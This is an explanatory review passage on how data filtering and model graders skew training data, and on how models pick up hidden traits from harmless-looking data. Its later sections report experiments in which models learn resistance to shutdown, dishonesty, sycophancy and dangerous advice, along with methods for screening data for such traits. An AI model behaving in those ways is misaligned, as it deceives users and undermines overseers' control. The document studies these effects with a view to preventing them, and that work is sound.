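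Subject affected scores more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 0.35 higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 0.25 higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered scores by about 0.05. The regression on schools didn't control for subject, so some rural papers may have scored lower because they covered events such as school dances instead of the election.

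Besides favouring wealthy districts, the filter failed to select for accuracy or good writing. It gave the same range of scores to articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the essay question explained far more of the variation in the filter's scores than the examiners' marks did, and essays about advertising scored highest by a wide margin. Poetry and plays that had won Pulitzer Prizes scored lower than fan fiction.

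Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, extended the approach to the web at large. They collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, extracted what the owners said about their interests, occupations and locations, and applied ten filters to another page from each site. Some filters were designed to select for quality and others for English. For most of the filters that give scores, they looked at which pages would remain if only the top 10 per cent were kept, and which would be lost if only the bottom 10 per cent were removed.

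A classifier that used pages linked on Reddit as its reference set put 43 per cent of game developers' pages in the top tenth, so a strict filter that kept only that tenth would roughly quadruple their share. A GPT-3-style classifier put 33 per cent of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth, so even a mild filter that removed only that tenth would cut their share by about a quarter (0.67/0.90 = 0.74). Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five model-based quality filters.

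The filters did not always favour more privileged sources. Nearly all of them favoured individuals over organisations, probably because company pages are short and repetitive. Lucy and colleagues had predicted the opposite, since organisations have professional editors. They also found no significant link between a country's scores and its economic output. Region mattered more for the language filters, one of which was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Some of those pages mix English with another language, and others contain local names that the filter doesn't recognise as English.

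In both studies, much of the apparent preference for certain people is a preference for the subjects they write about. This can still harm people whose subjects are disfavoured, since a home inspector, for example, will mostly write about houses.

### FineWeb-Edu and other current filters

FineWeb-Edu's rubric also favours some subjects over others. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, whose Wikipedia-style rewriting experiment was described earlier, ran its classifier on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas. Science was among the highest scorers, and filtering at the usual threshold of 3 or 4 left some areas heavily over-represented. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) note in *propella-1* that FineWeb-Edu's own developers had reported a tilt towards education, history and science and away from entertainment, business and travel. They add that legal analysis or a technical specification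 can contain a lot of reasoning and still score low because it doesn't teach.

One alternative is a small model that labels each document on 18 properties, including depth of reasoning, commercial bias and intended audience. A developer can then select for deep reasoning without also selecting for a classroom tone. Developers still make value choices, but they have to state them. The labels come from other language models, whose preferences carry over.

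In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. An automatic classifier identified AAL in 0.03 per cent of FineWeb's documents and 0.0009 per cent of FineWeb-Edu's, so the educational filter apparently cut its share about 30-fold. In a separate test of 16 filters on web pages, 13 were more likely to remove AAL than mainstream white English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text.

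These figures should be read with caution, because the classifier that finds AAL makes many mistakes. When native speakers checked its results in another web collection, C4, they found features of AAL in 45 per cent of the texts to which it gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23 per cent of those above 0.9. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The test of 16 filters used only texts above 0.8, so some of the texts the filters rejected were probably junk that they were right to reject. The study's other comparisons agree with its main result, though. For example, filtering with C4's list of banned words reduced the frequency of every AAL feature the researchers measured.

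In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) applied four filters for harmful content to sentences from Common Crawl. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual vocabulary that C4's developers had used flagged 77 per cent of those that mentioned transgender people and 49 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people. The figures for women and men were 61 and 47 per cent. These rates overstate how often an ordinary mention gets removed, because they leave out sentences that no filter flagged. In the same group, the word list flagged 99 per cent of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, whereas a classifier trained on abusive Reddit posts flagged 0.4 per cent.

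Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5 per cent of the text that filters had flagged in a sample of 500 sentences. The sample was chosen to include many cases on which the systems disagreed, so it can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. The students wanted to keep 76 sentences as practical information, including one about how people examine warts, and 54 as political viewpoints.

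### One standard in many languages

Developers have applied the educational standard to other languages. *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) reports that its developers used a threshold on an educational or scientific score to reduce a Portuguese collection from 120 billion tokens to about 10 billion. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) uses FineWeb-Edu's five-point scale. Its researchers chose a model as grader using 50 Romanian texts and 50 translated from English. The translated texts kept the scores that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had given the originals.

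In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier doesn't need examples in the language it filters. A classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages almost as a French classifier did, with a correlation of 0.88. A language model trained on the pages it selected scored higher on average on French tests than one trained on the French classifier's selection.

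The classifiers may have learned features of good writing that all these languages share, or they may have learned the format of their positive examples, which for every language came from the same few kinds of source, such as exam questions and chatbot instructions. Turki and colleagues say they can't tell which. If the classifiers learned the format, none of them will favour a form of writing that is respected in French but has no counterpart in those sources.

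### What model graders prefer

Developers train rubric classifiers on grades that language models assign, and they also use models to choose post-training data. The preferences of these models therefore affect which data is selected.

The best-known suspicion is that models favour their own writing. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on programs, which can be checked by running them. Among programs that had failed a test, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. The ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the twelve judges. For six of these it was between 1.2 and 2.2, but for GPT-5 it was 20.

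The figure for GPT-5 is less alarming than it looks, because it is a ratio of two small error rates, which can easily be large. GPT-5 judged 97 per cent of all the tests correctly. A model that missed a bug when writing a program will also tend to miss it when grading, which is a shared error more than favouritism. Either way, faulty programs like the judge's own get through the selector.

Medical conversations have no such ground truth, so Pombal and colleagues used a panel of judges as the reference. They found that self-preference could shift a model's score by up to 10 points, although some judges graded themselves more harshly than they graded others. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every medical judge it tested on single questions ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias. By contrast,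 *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after accounting for the quality of the work. Strong models had given themselves high marks, but most of the other judges had also rated those models highly.

For data selection, models' shared preference for model-written text may matter more than each model's preference for its own. In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between a human's and a model's description of the same product, scientific paper or film. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices. The models picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for people. But a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than its general preferences predicted,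 which could be chance.

From a pool containing one human and one GPT-4 version of each description, any of these models would select a training set with at least 77 per cent GPT-4 prose. A panel of models reduces the effect of any one model's preference for its own style, but it can't cancel a preference they all share. The models in this experiment are now old, and the preference isn't universal. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no strong bias when a model compared web documents with another model's rewrites of them.

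Training data may create the preference. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) fine-tuned search models on human-written passages and on model-written versions of them. One search model strongly favoured whichever kind of text it was trained on. Search models aren't graders, but if graders behave similarly, selecting model-written text as training data will lead the next grader to select more of it.

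### Length, confidence and politics

Graders once favoured long answers, and attempts to fix this have sometimes gone too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words and a padded correct answer of about 480. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had worked to remove the bias towards length, chose the correct answer less often when it was padded.

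All five reward models penalised expressions of doubt. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. Every model also scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. A developer who selects answers this way will collect confident mistakes and discard honest uncertainty, which is a problem for questions at the edge of anyone's knowledge. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activity. This was much less effective for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe) and for sensitivity to particular models' styles. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias at a time can push training towards another, because traits such as length and sycophancy occur together.

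A grader may not follow a standard even when it is written down. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a model compared answers under principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to its choices gave sycophancy a positive weight.

The evidence on politics is weaker. To check its judges, *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three models rate a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced reply on a scale where positive numbers mean left. The average scores were 50, −62 and 16 respectively. The balanced reply may have leaned slightly left, or the judges may have misplaced the centre. The test didn't measure which replies the judges would keep, and a grader with a skewed idea of the centre could still select political text fairly.

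Social status has a clearer effect. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that models reviewing scientific papers gave lower ratings to authors from lower-ranked institutions and higher ratings to senior authors, though in a few cases they overcompensated. A model that grades scientific papers for training could show the same bias if it sees the title page. Removing names and affiliations first would take little effort.

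### What benchmarks reward

Influence scores and mixture searches avoid these tastes because they don't grade the text. Their w depends on whether a document improves benchmark scores, but benchmarks cover only certain subjects. Deas and colleagues note that two of the most widely used benchmarks draw on video captions and academic exams, and that such sources rarely contain AAL. A page written in AAL therefore has little chance of improving the scores.

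A benchmark question normally needs one answer that a program can check, which suits chemistry and dates but not whether a poem works or a tax is fair. A good essay on either of those earns credit only through side effects, such as teaching vocabulary. In the searches behind Olmix, literature lost share to software development once the limit on repeating data allowed it, which fits this pattern. Practical knowledge has a better chance of earning credit because tests of physical and social common sense exist, but they cover everyday situations rather than skills like inspecting a roof.

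Sometimes exam questions are used both to train the filter and to test the model trained on the filtered text. Turki and colleagues' positive examples include questions from multilingual versions of MMLU and from a collection of exams called Include, and their tests include versions of both. With the classifier trained on many languages, the Spanish model's score on Include rose from 34.9 to 38.9 per cent. Its scores on tests of common sense and logical inference also rose, so the benefit isn't confined to exams. But none of the tests could have shown a loss in other areas, such as the quality of the model's fiction.

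### Exclusions that developers announce

Some developers decide openly what a model shouldn't learn. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models lacked this knowledge and resisted attempts to restore it through further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

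The covariance formula applies here too, and a filter for dangerous biology will presumably also remove some legitimate virology. But here the developers named the trait they wanted to reduce and measured the result, so others can dispute the choice or check the side effects. Publishing the rule isn't enough by itself. Anyone could read C4's word list, but whose writing it removed became clear only after later audits.

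### What can be said for the filters

Any selection favours some sources, and so does an unfiltered crawl, which over-represents people who publish a lot online and companies with something to sell. Gururangan and colleagues accept this, and argue for having reasons for the choice and documenting it.

Much of the excluded text also has little value. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model, found that many low-scoring pages were adverts, social media activity logs and index pages. Lucy and colleagues found that many pages on heavily filtered topics, such as fashion and online shops, just listed products. A group's share of the data can therefore fall because the filter removed its spam. To tell whether this is the cause, an auditor would have to compare finished writing by members of the group with finished writing by others. The study of school newspapers comes closest to doing this.

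A lower threshold keeps most of the benefit and causes less of the shift. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which introduces a collection of openly licensed text, used DCLM's classifier with an extremely low threshold, just to remove noise.

Mixture weights can also restore a group's share. In the dialect example, counting each remaining dialect page 2.67 times would raise the share from 4 to 10 per cent. But these are the dialect pages that the filter scored highest, presumably the ones closest to standard English, and repeating them doesn't restore the pages it removed. Setting a separate threshold for each group before filtering is better. If the filter passed the top tenth of the dialect pages and the top tenth of the rest, the share would stay at 10 per cent and the selection would include two and a half times as many different dialect pages. Both methods require someone to identify the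 group first, which is still difficult for dialects.

### From the filter to the model's conduct

The strongest evidence that selection changes a finished model concerns the model's knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* trained comparable models with and without the excluded material, so the filter must have caused the difference in knowledge. Earlier sections described similar results for ordinary skills, such as recognising toxic text.

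There is also some direct evidence for manner. When the researchers behind *From Constitutions to Control* added a penalty for sycophancy to the reward, the models they trained with it became less sensitive to users' stated opinions. This happened with all three base models, and with types of text that hadn't appeared in training. Preferences in a reward model probably carry over to conduct more directly than those in a pretraining filter, because training rewards the model for satisfying them. (The next section covers cases in which data that looks harmless changes a model's conduct.)

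For dialect, region and class, the evidence linking filters to worse model performance is mostly circumstantial. Gururangan and colleagues cite findings that dialogue systems perform worse with minority dialects of English. Filters that removed those dialects could explain this, but so could a web that contained little of them, and Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. The audits of school newspapers, websites and African American Language measured what filters keep but did not include training models on it.

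A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in the filter, one with a single threshold and one with a threshold for each dialect. Speakers of those dialects would then use both models. The test would have to measure how well each model understands a dialect separately from the style it writes in. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, so a model could serve them better by learning to understand African American Language without learning to write it.

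## Traits that models acquire from data that looks harmless

A selector can understand and approve every example in a dataset and still not foresee what a model will learn from it. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well people predict such effects. They assembled 6,575 datasets of about 150 questions and answers each. Many read like ordinary post-training data, but all changed a model's behaviour in some other area. For example, after training on one set of everyday questions, a model responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

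Twenty-one machine-learning researchers each read eight datasets and guessed which of eight behaviours training on each one would cause. Many datasets caused more than one, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The researchers were right 63 per cent of the time and a frontier language model 86 per cent. The model's result is less impressive than it looks, because when it missed the intended behaviour, it usually guessed resistance to shutdown, which two thirds of the datasets also caused. If only the intended behaviour counts, the model was right 57 per cent of the time and the researchers 21 per cent, while a random guess would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

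The problem has also occurred in a model in public use. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset on business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. Anthropic left this training out of the next version, Claude Opus 4.8. The *System Card* (2026) for that model reports markedly better honesty when it works as an agent, but somewhat more vulnerability to prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains hidden instructions. The omitted training had also covered robustness against adversarial agents, so its removal may be connected to the increased vulnerability, though the models differ in other ways too.

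### Preferences that pass through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. In their best-known experiment, a "teacher" model instructed to love a particular animal wrote sequences of numbers, and a filter removed anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers. A "student", which started as a copy of the same model without the instructions, then trained on the lists. It named that animal as its favourite more often than a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instructions.

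Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect with Qwen2.5-7B, which anyone can download. They also tested whether a preference for a politician would transfer. After training on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, the student named Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, while the comparison student did so in 0.06 per cent.

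The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a French model. It was also generally weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. Sometimes the effect reversed, and Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals.

Inspecting the numbers one sequence at a time would not have revealed the preference. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the two teachers' sequences apart. Given one sequence from each, it would pick the right one 53 per cent of the time. But if that slight advantage is real, the two groups' average scores differ by about 0.11 standard deviations, and averaging 10,000 sequences reduces the random error to 0.01. A dataset can therefore contain a clear signal even though no single example does. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using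 Text Optimization* (2026) supports this with a method that approximately recovered the teacher's instructions from such data, even when students based on Llama 3 hardly changed after training on it.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, imitation moves the student towards the teacher whatever the data is about. Suppose the student has parameters θ₀ and the teacher has parameters θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. On a given input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

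ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the learning rate. The inner product of this change with the teacher's own change is

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. Its output on number tasks is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. The teacher is the same model with a raised by 0.10. If a student starts as the original model and learns to match the teacher's numbers by gradient descent, a and b will each rise by 0.05, because both affect the numbers equally. The student therefore picks up half of the teacher's extra preference for owls. In an unrelated model, the preference for owls might depend on a − b, and the same training would leave it unchanged. This fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that traits generally didn't pass between models with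 different starting points.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect after many steps. It also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, but in the number experiments only the teacher's instructions had changed.

The student could also match the numbers by raising b alone, without acquiring a liking for owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that something similar explains why the effect is so unreliable. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original parameters alone and training a small add-on. The proportion of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to as much as 50.4 per cent, depending on the size of the add-on, but reached only 10.3 per cent with the largest one. When the researchers trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared. It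 also usually faded if the standing instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing.

These results don't fully explain the original ones. Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. According to Nature Asia, the researchers describe the mechanism as unclear and the traits they tested as simplistic.

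Ordinary prose can also pass on a preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a preference for an animal paraphrased text, and strict filters checked that the content stayed the same. In tests with a single model, GPT-4.1 nano, two of five animal preferences passed strongly to the student, two passed weakly and one did not pass at all. This matters to developers who have models rewrite web pages before training, especially those who use self-generated data, where the teacher and the student come from the same model family.

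### Misconduct that spreads beyond its subject

Also in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security holes without telling users about them. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by giving dangerous advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It didn't occur when the requests explained that the insecure code was for a class on computer security, so the code alone can't have been the cause. A competent programmer would have flagged this dataset as bad, but probably wouldn't have expected the harm to reach beyond programming.

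Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that this kind of spread follows a fairly regular pattern. They trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave similar answers in other subjects. If p_in is the rate in the training subject and p_out the rate in another, the results were close to a straight line:

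Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50 per cent of medical questions would do so for 31 per cent of do-it-yourself questions. If the medical rate rose to 84 per cent, the other would rise to 62.

The line differed between pairs of subjects but was largely the same across the five models. A line fitted to four of the models typically explained 67 per cent of the variation in the fifth for unsafe answers and 94 per cent for sycophantic ones. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes limited the spread only by weakening what the model learned in the first place. Training only the last few layers made the line less steep for unsafe answers but not for sycophancy.

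Later training can hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained first on insecure code and then on helpful, harmless conversations. In standard tests, their misconduct declined as the researchers added harmless data, but it persisted when the instructions set up a coding task, which resembled the insecure-code training.

### When every example is acceptable

An audit for bad examples would catch insecure code, but other experiments used data with no bad examples to find. Betley and colleagues found that training on outdated names for birds could make a model behave as if it were in the nineteenth century. Owain Evans, who worked on that research, told Zershaaneh Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours Podcast about a model trained on harmless personal facts, such as a favourite composer, that matched Adolf Hitler. After training, the model began to identify as Hitler.

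A simple calculation suggests why checking the facts one at a time would not help. If ten independent facts are each true of one person in ten, each fact fits about 800 million people. All ten together fit only one person in ten billion, so the combination can identify someone.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, found that models can learn a behaviour where it is acceptable and repeat it where it is wrong. For example, advice to share data is good for researchers but bad for a mobile app maker that holds its users' data. The team trained four models on 1,000 acceptable examples from one setting and tested them in another where the same behaviour would be wrong. Training on advice about sharing research data raised the share of bad answers about privacy from 0.2–2.4 per cent to 11.9–31.2 per cent. Training on advice about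 livestock breeding, where choosing animals by sex is normal, raised the share of bad answers about the treatment of men and women to 29.2–51.1 per cent.

A general test of emergent misalignment would have missed the privacy problem, because at most 2 per cent of the models' answers on it were bad. Adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help with privacy. Adding 50 good examples about users' privacy brought the models back to roughly where they had started, but a developer would first have to know that privacy was the problem.

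The researchers designed each test question to resemble a training question, which makes a mistaken transfer more likely. Rewording the questions weakened the effect but did not remove it. The effect also appeared with 391 real examples from Dolly, a collection of instructions and responses, that ask the reader to choose between options. One asks which vehicles to avoid if you don't want to risk a flat tyre. Training on these examples made models more willing to name groups of people to avoid hiring, such as older or disabled applicants. Random examples from Dolly had a smaller effect, so a developer who used the whole collection would probably see less of it.

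### Text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining data contains much writing about AI, including science fiction and research on how AI might deceive people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model's behaviour reflects the text about AI in its training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One version of the data left out most of this text. Two others added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

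Each test question gave the model a situation and two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers based the synthetic documents on some of the questions and set aside the rest to see whether the effect also appeared on the held-out questions.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices (%), questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices (%), other questions |
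|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

A model with no tendency either way would pick the misaligned action half the time, and the 45 and 51 per cent are both close to that. Adding bad examples also had a small effect, which did not carry over to the other questions. The evidence for good examples is much stronger, and adding them worked better than removing text about AI, which meant replacing about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents.

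All the models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had been trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the one trained with added good examples did so 9 per cent of the time. Post-training had narrowed the gap between them from 36 points to 25, so roughly 70 per cent of it remained. Surprisingly, the model trained with additional bad examples ended up with a lower rate than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the bad behaviour may have made it easier for post-training to target.

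Most of the benefit doesn't require a new pretraining run. When the good examples were in only the last 1 per cent of training, the rate after post-training was 15.2 per cent, compared with 13.2 per cent when they were included throughout. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 points. Some of that drop may be chance, since the researchers ran each version only once.

The test measures which of two options a small model selects, and a large model with tools might act differently. The study's models also became broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful data, despite the good examples. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* addresses the same concern about AI agents, which also learn from stories of people losing control of AI. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) demonstrates the desired assistant's behaviour during pretraining, rather than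 only describing well-behaved AI systems.

### Screening data for a trait

Developers would like to detect such effects before training. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, compare data with a direction in the model's internal activity. To find the direction for dishonesty, for example, a developer collects dishonest and honest answers to the same questions and subtracts the model's average activity on one group from its average activity on the other:

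v = mean(dishonest) − mean(honest).

Training a model on answers whose activity lies further along v than that of its own answers to the same prompts should push the model towards dishonesty. Measuring this difference takes a forward pass for each example, plus the compute to generate the model's own answer. Concept influence instead uses a direction like v as the target in the influence formula. It takes more compute because it needs gradients. Both methods require the developer to name the trait and provide examples of it.

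*PRISM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on data that mixed sound examples with insecure code or wrong answers in mathematics or medicine. The researchers used each method to rank the examples, removed the same number each time, and trained a model on the rest. Their own method, also called PRISM, is a version of influence that gives more weight to the target examples whose bad answers the model is already likely to give. The results below are averages over 20 combinations of model, subject and share of harmful data.

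| How examples were removed | Dishonest answers after training (%) |
|---|---|
| None removed | 57.2 |
| At random | 56.9 |
| A language model judged each example | 57.0 |
| Similarity to the trait's direction | 55.5 |
| Difference from the model's own answers along that direction | 56.9 |
| Concept influence | 56.9 |
| PRISM | 53.1 |

Concept influence and the version of persona vectors that uses the model's own answers did no better than random removal. These methods may do better in other tests, since Lin and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, each result comes from a single run, and dishonesty is only one trait. Even PRISM ranked a harmful example above a sound one only about 66 per cent of the time.

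A screen for a general trait can also miss a specific one. Bakman and colleagues found that the directions for their three kinds of misconduct were almost at right angles to one another. A developer who screened for general misalignment would therefore probably miss the privacy problem.

Removing suspicious documents can also make a model worse. In the toxicity experiment that Matlin and colleagues describe, deleting the most influential half of the documents reduced toxicity by a third but made the model's predictions of ordinary text 21 per cent worse.

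A small test run, like those in a mixture search, measures a dataset's effect directly. Ye and colleagues found their datasets' effects with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 82 per cent of the datasets had the same effect on a model eight times larger. For 72 per cent, the effect appeared in all five other models they tried, but this fell to 53 per cent for the datasets that all three language models used as auditors had misjudged. Some effects disappeared when they repeated the training.

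Fine-tuning a small model on 150 examples takes little compute, so a developer could repeat the run several times. The line that Mukherjee and colleagues fitted could then help estimate how far a known trait will spread, although fitting it takes many runs and separate tests in each subject. The developer still has to decide which behaviours to test, and in which settings. The method that recovers a teacher's instructions doesn't require anyone to name the trait first, but it looks for instructions that explain the data, and there may be no such instructions for a mixture from thousands of writers.

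### How much carries over to large, mixed datasets

Most of these experiments trained a model on a small dataset in which every example pushed in the same direction. Lin and colleagues instead mixed harmful examples with sound ones. With 1 per cent harmful examples, the models were less dishonest after training than before in all five combinations of model and subject. They were more dishonest in two of the five at 10 per cent, in four at 20 per cent and in all five at 50 per cent. The sound examples may have made the models more honest, so a small share of harmful ones could still have done some damage.

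The share alone doesn't determine the outcome. Documents about well-behaved AI made up only 1 per cent of Tice and colleagues' data but changed the results a lot, probably because little else in the data showed so clearly what an AI should do in the situations they tested. Bakman and colleagues' 4,000 general safety examples outnumbered the training examples four to one but had little effect, whereas 50 relevant ones were enough. It seems that unrelated data gives limited protection, while even a few examples of the right behaviour in the affected setting can help a lot. A large, varied dataset is more likely to include such examples for everyday behaviour than for unusual situations.

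Subliminal learning is probably a minor concern in pretraining on web text. That text comes from many writers and models, most of which don't share the new model's starting point, and developers normally train all the parameters. Self-generated post-training data is more likely to pass on traits this way, because a single earlier version of the model may write most of it. A preference too weak for a reader to notice could then be present throughout the dataset.

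The Claude Opus 4.7 case is the best evidence that a side effect can persist despite the scale and variety of commercial training. It provides little evidence of how common such effects are, because it involves only one dataset and developers may have failed to notice or report other cases.
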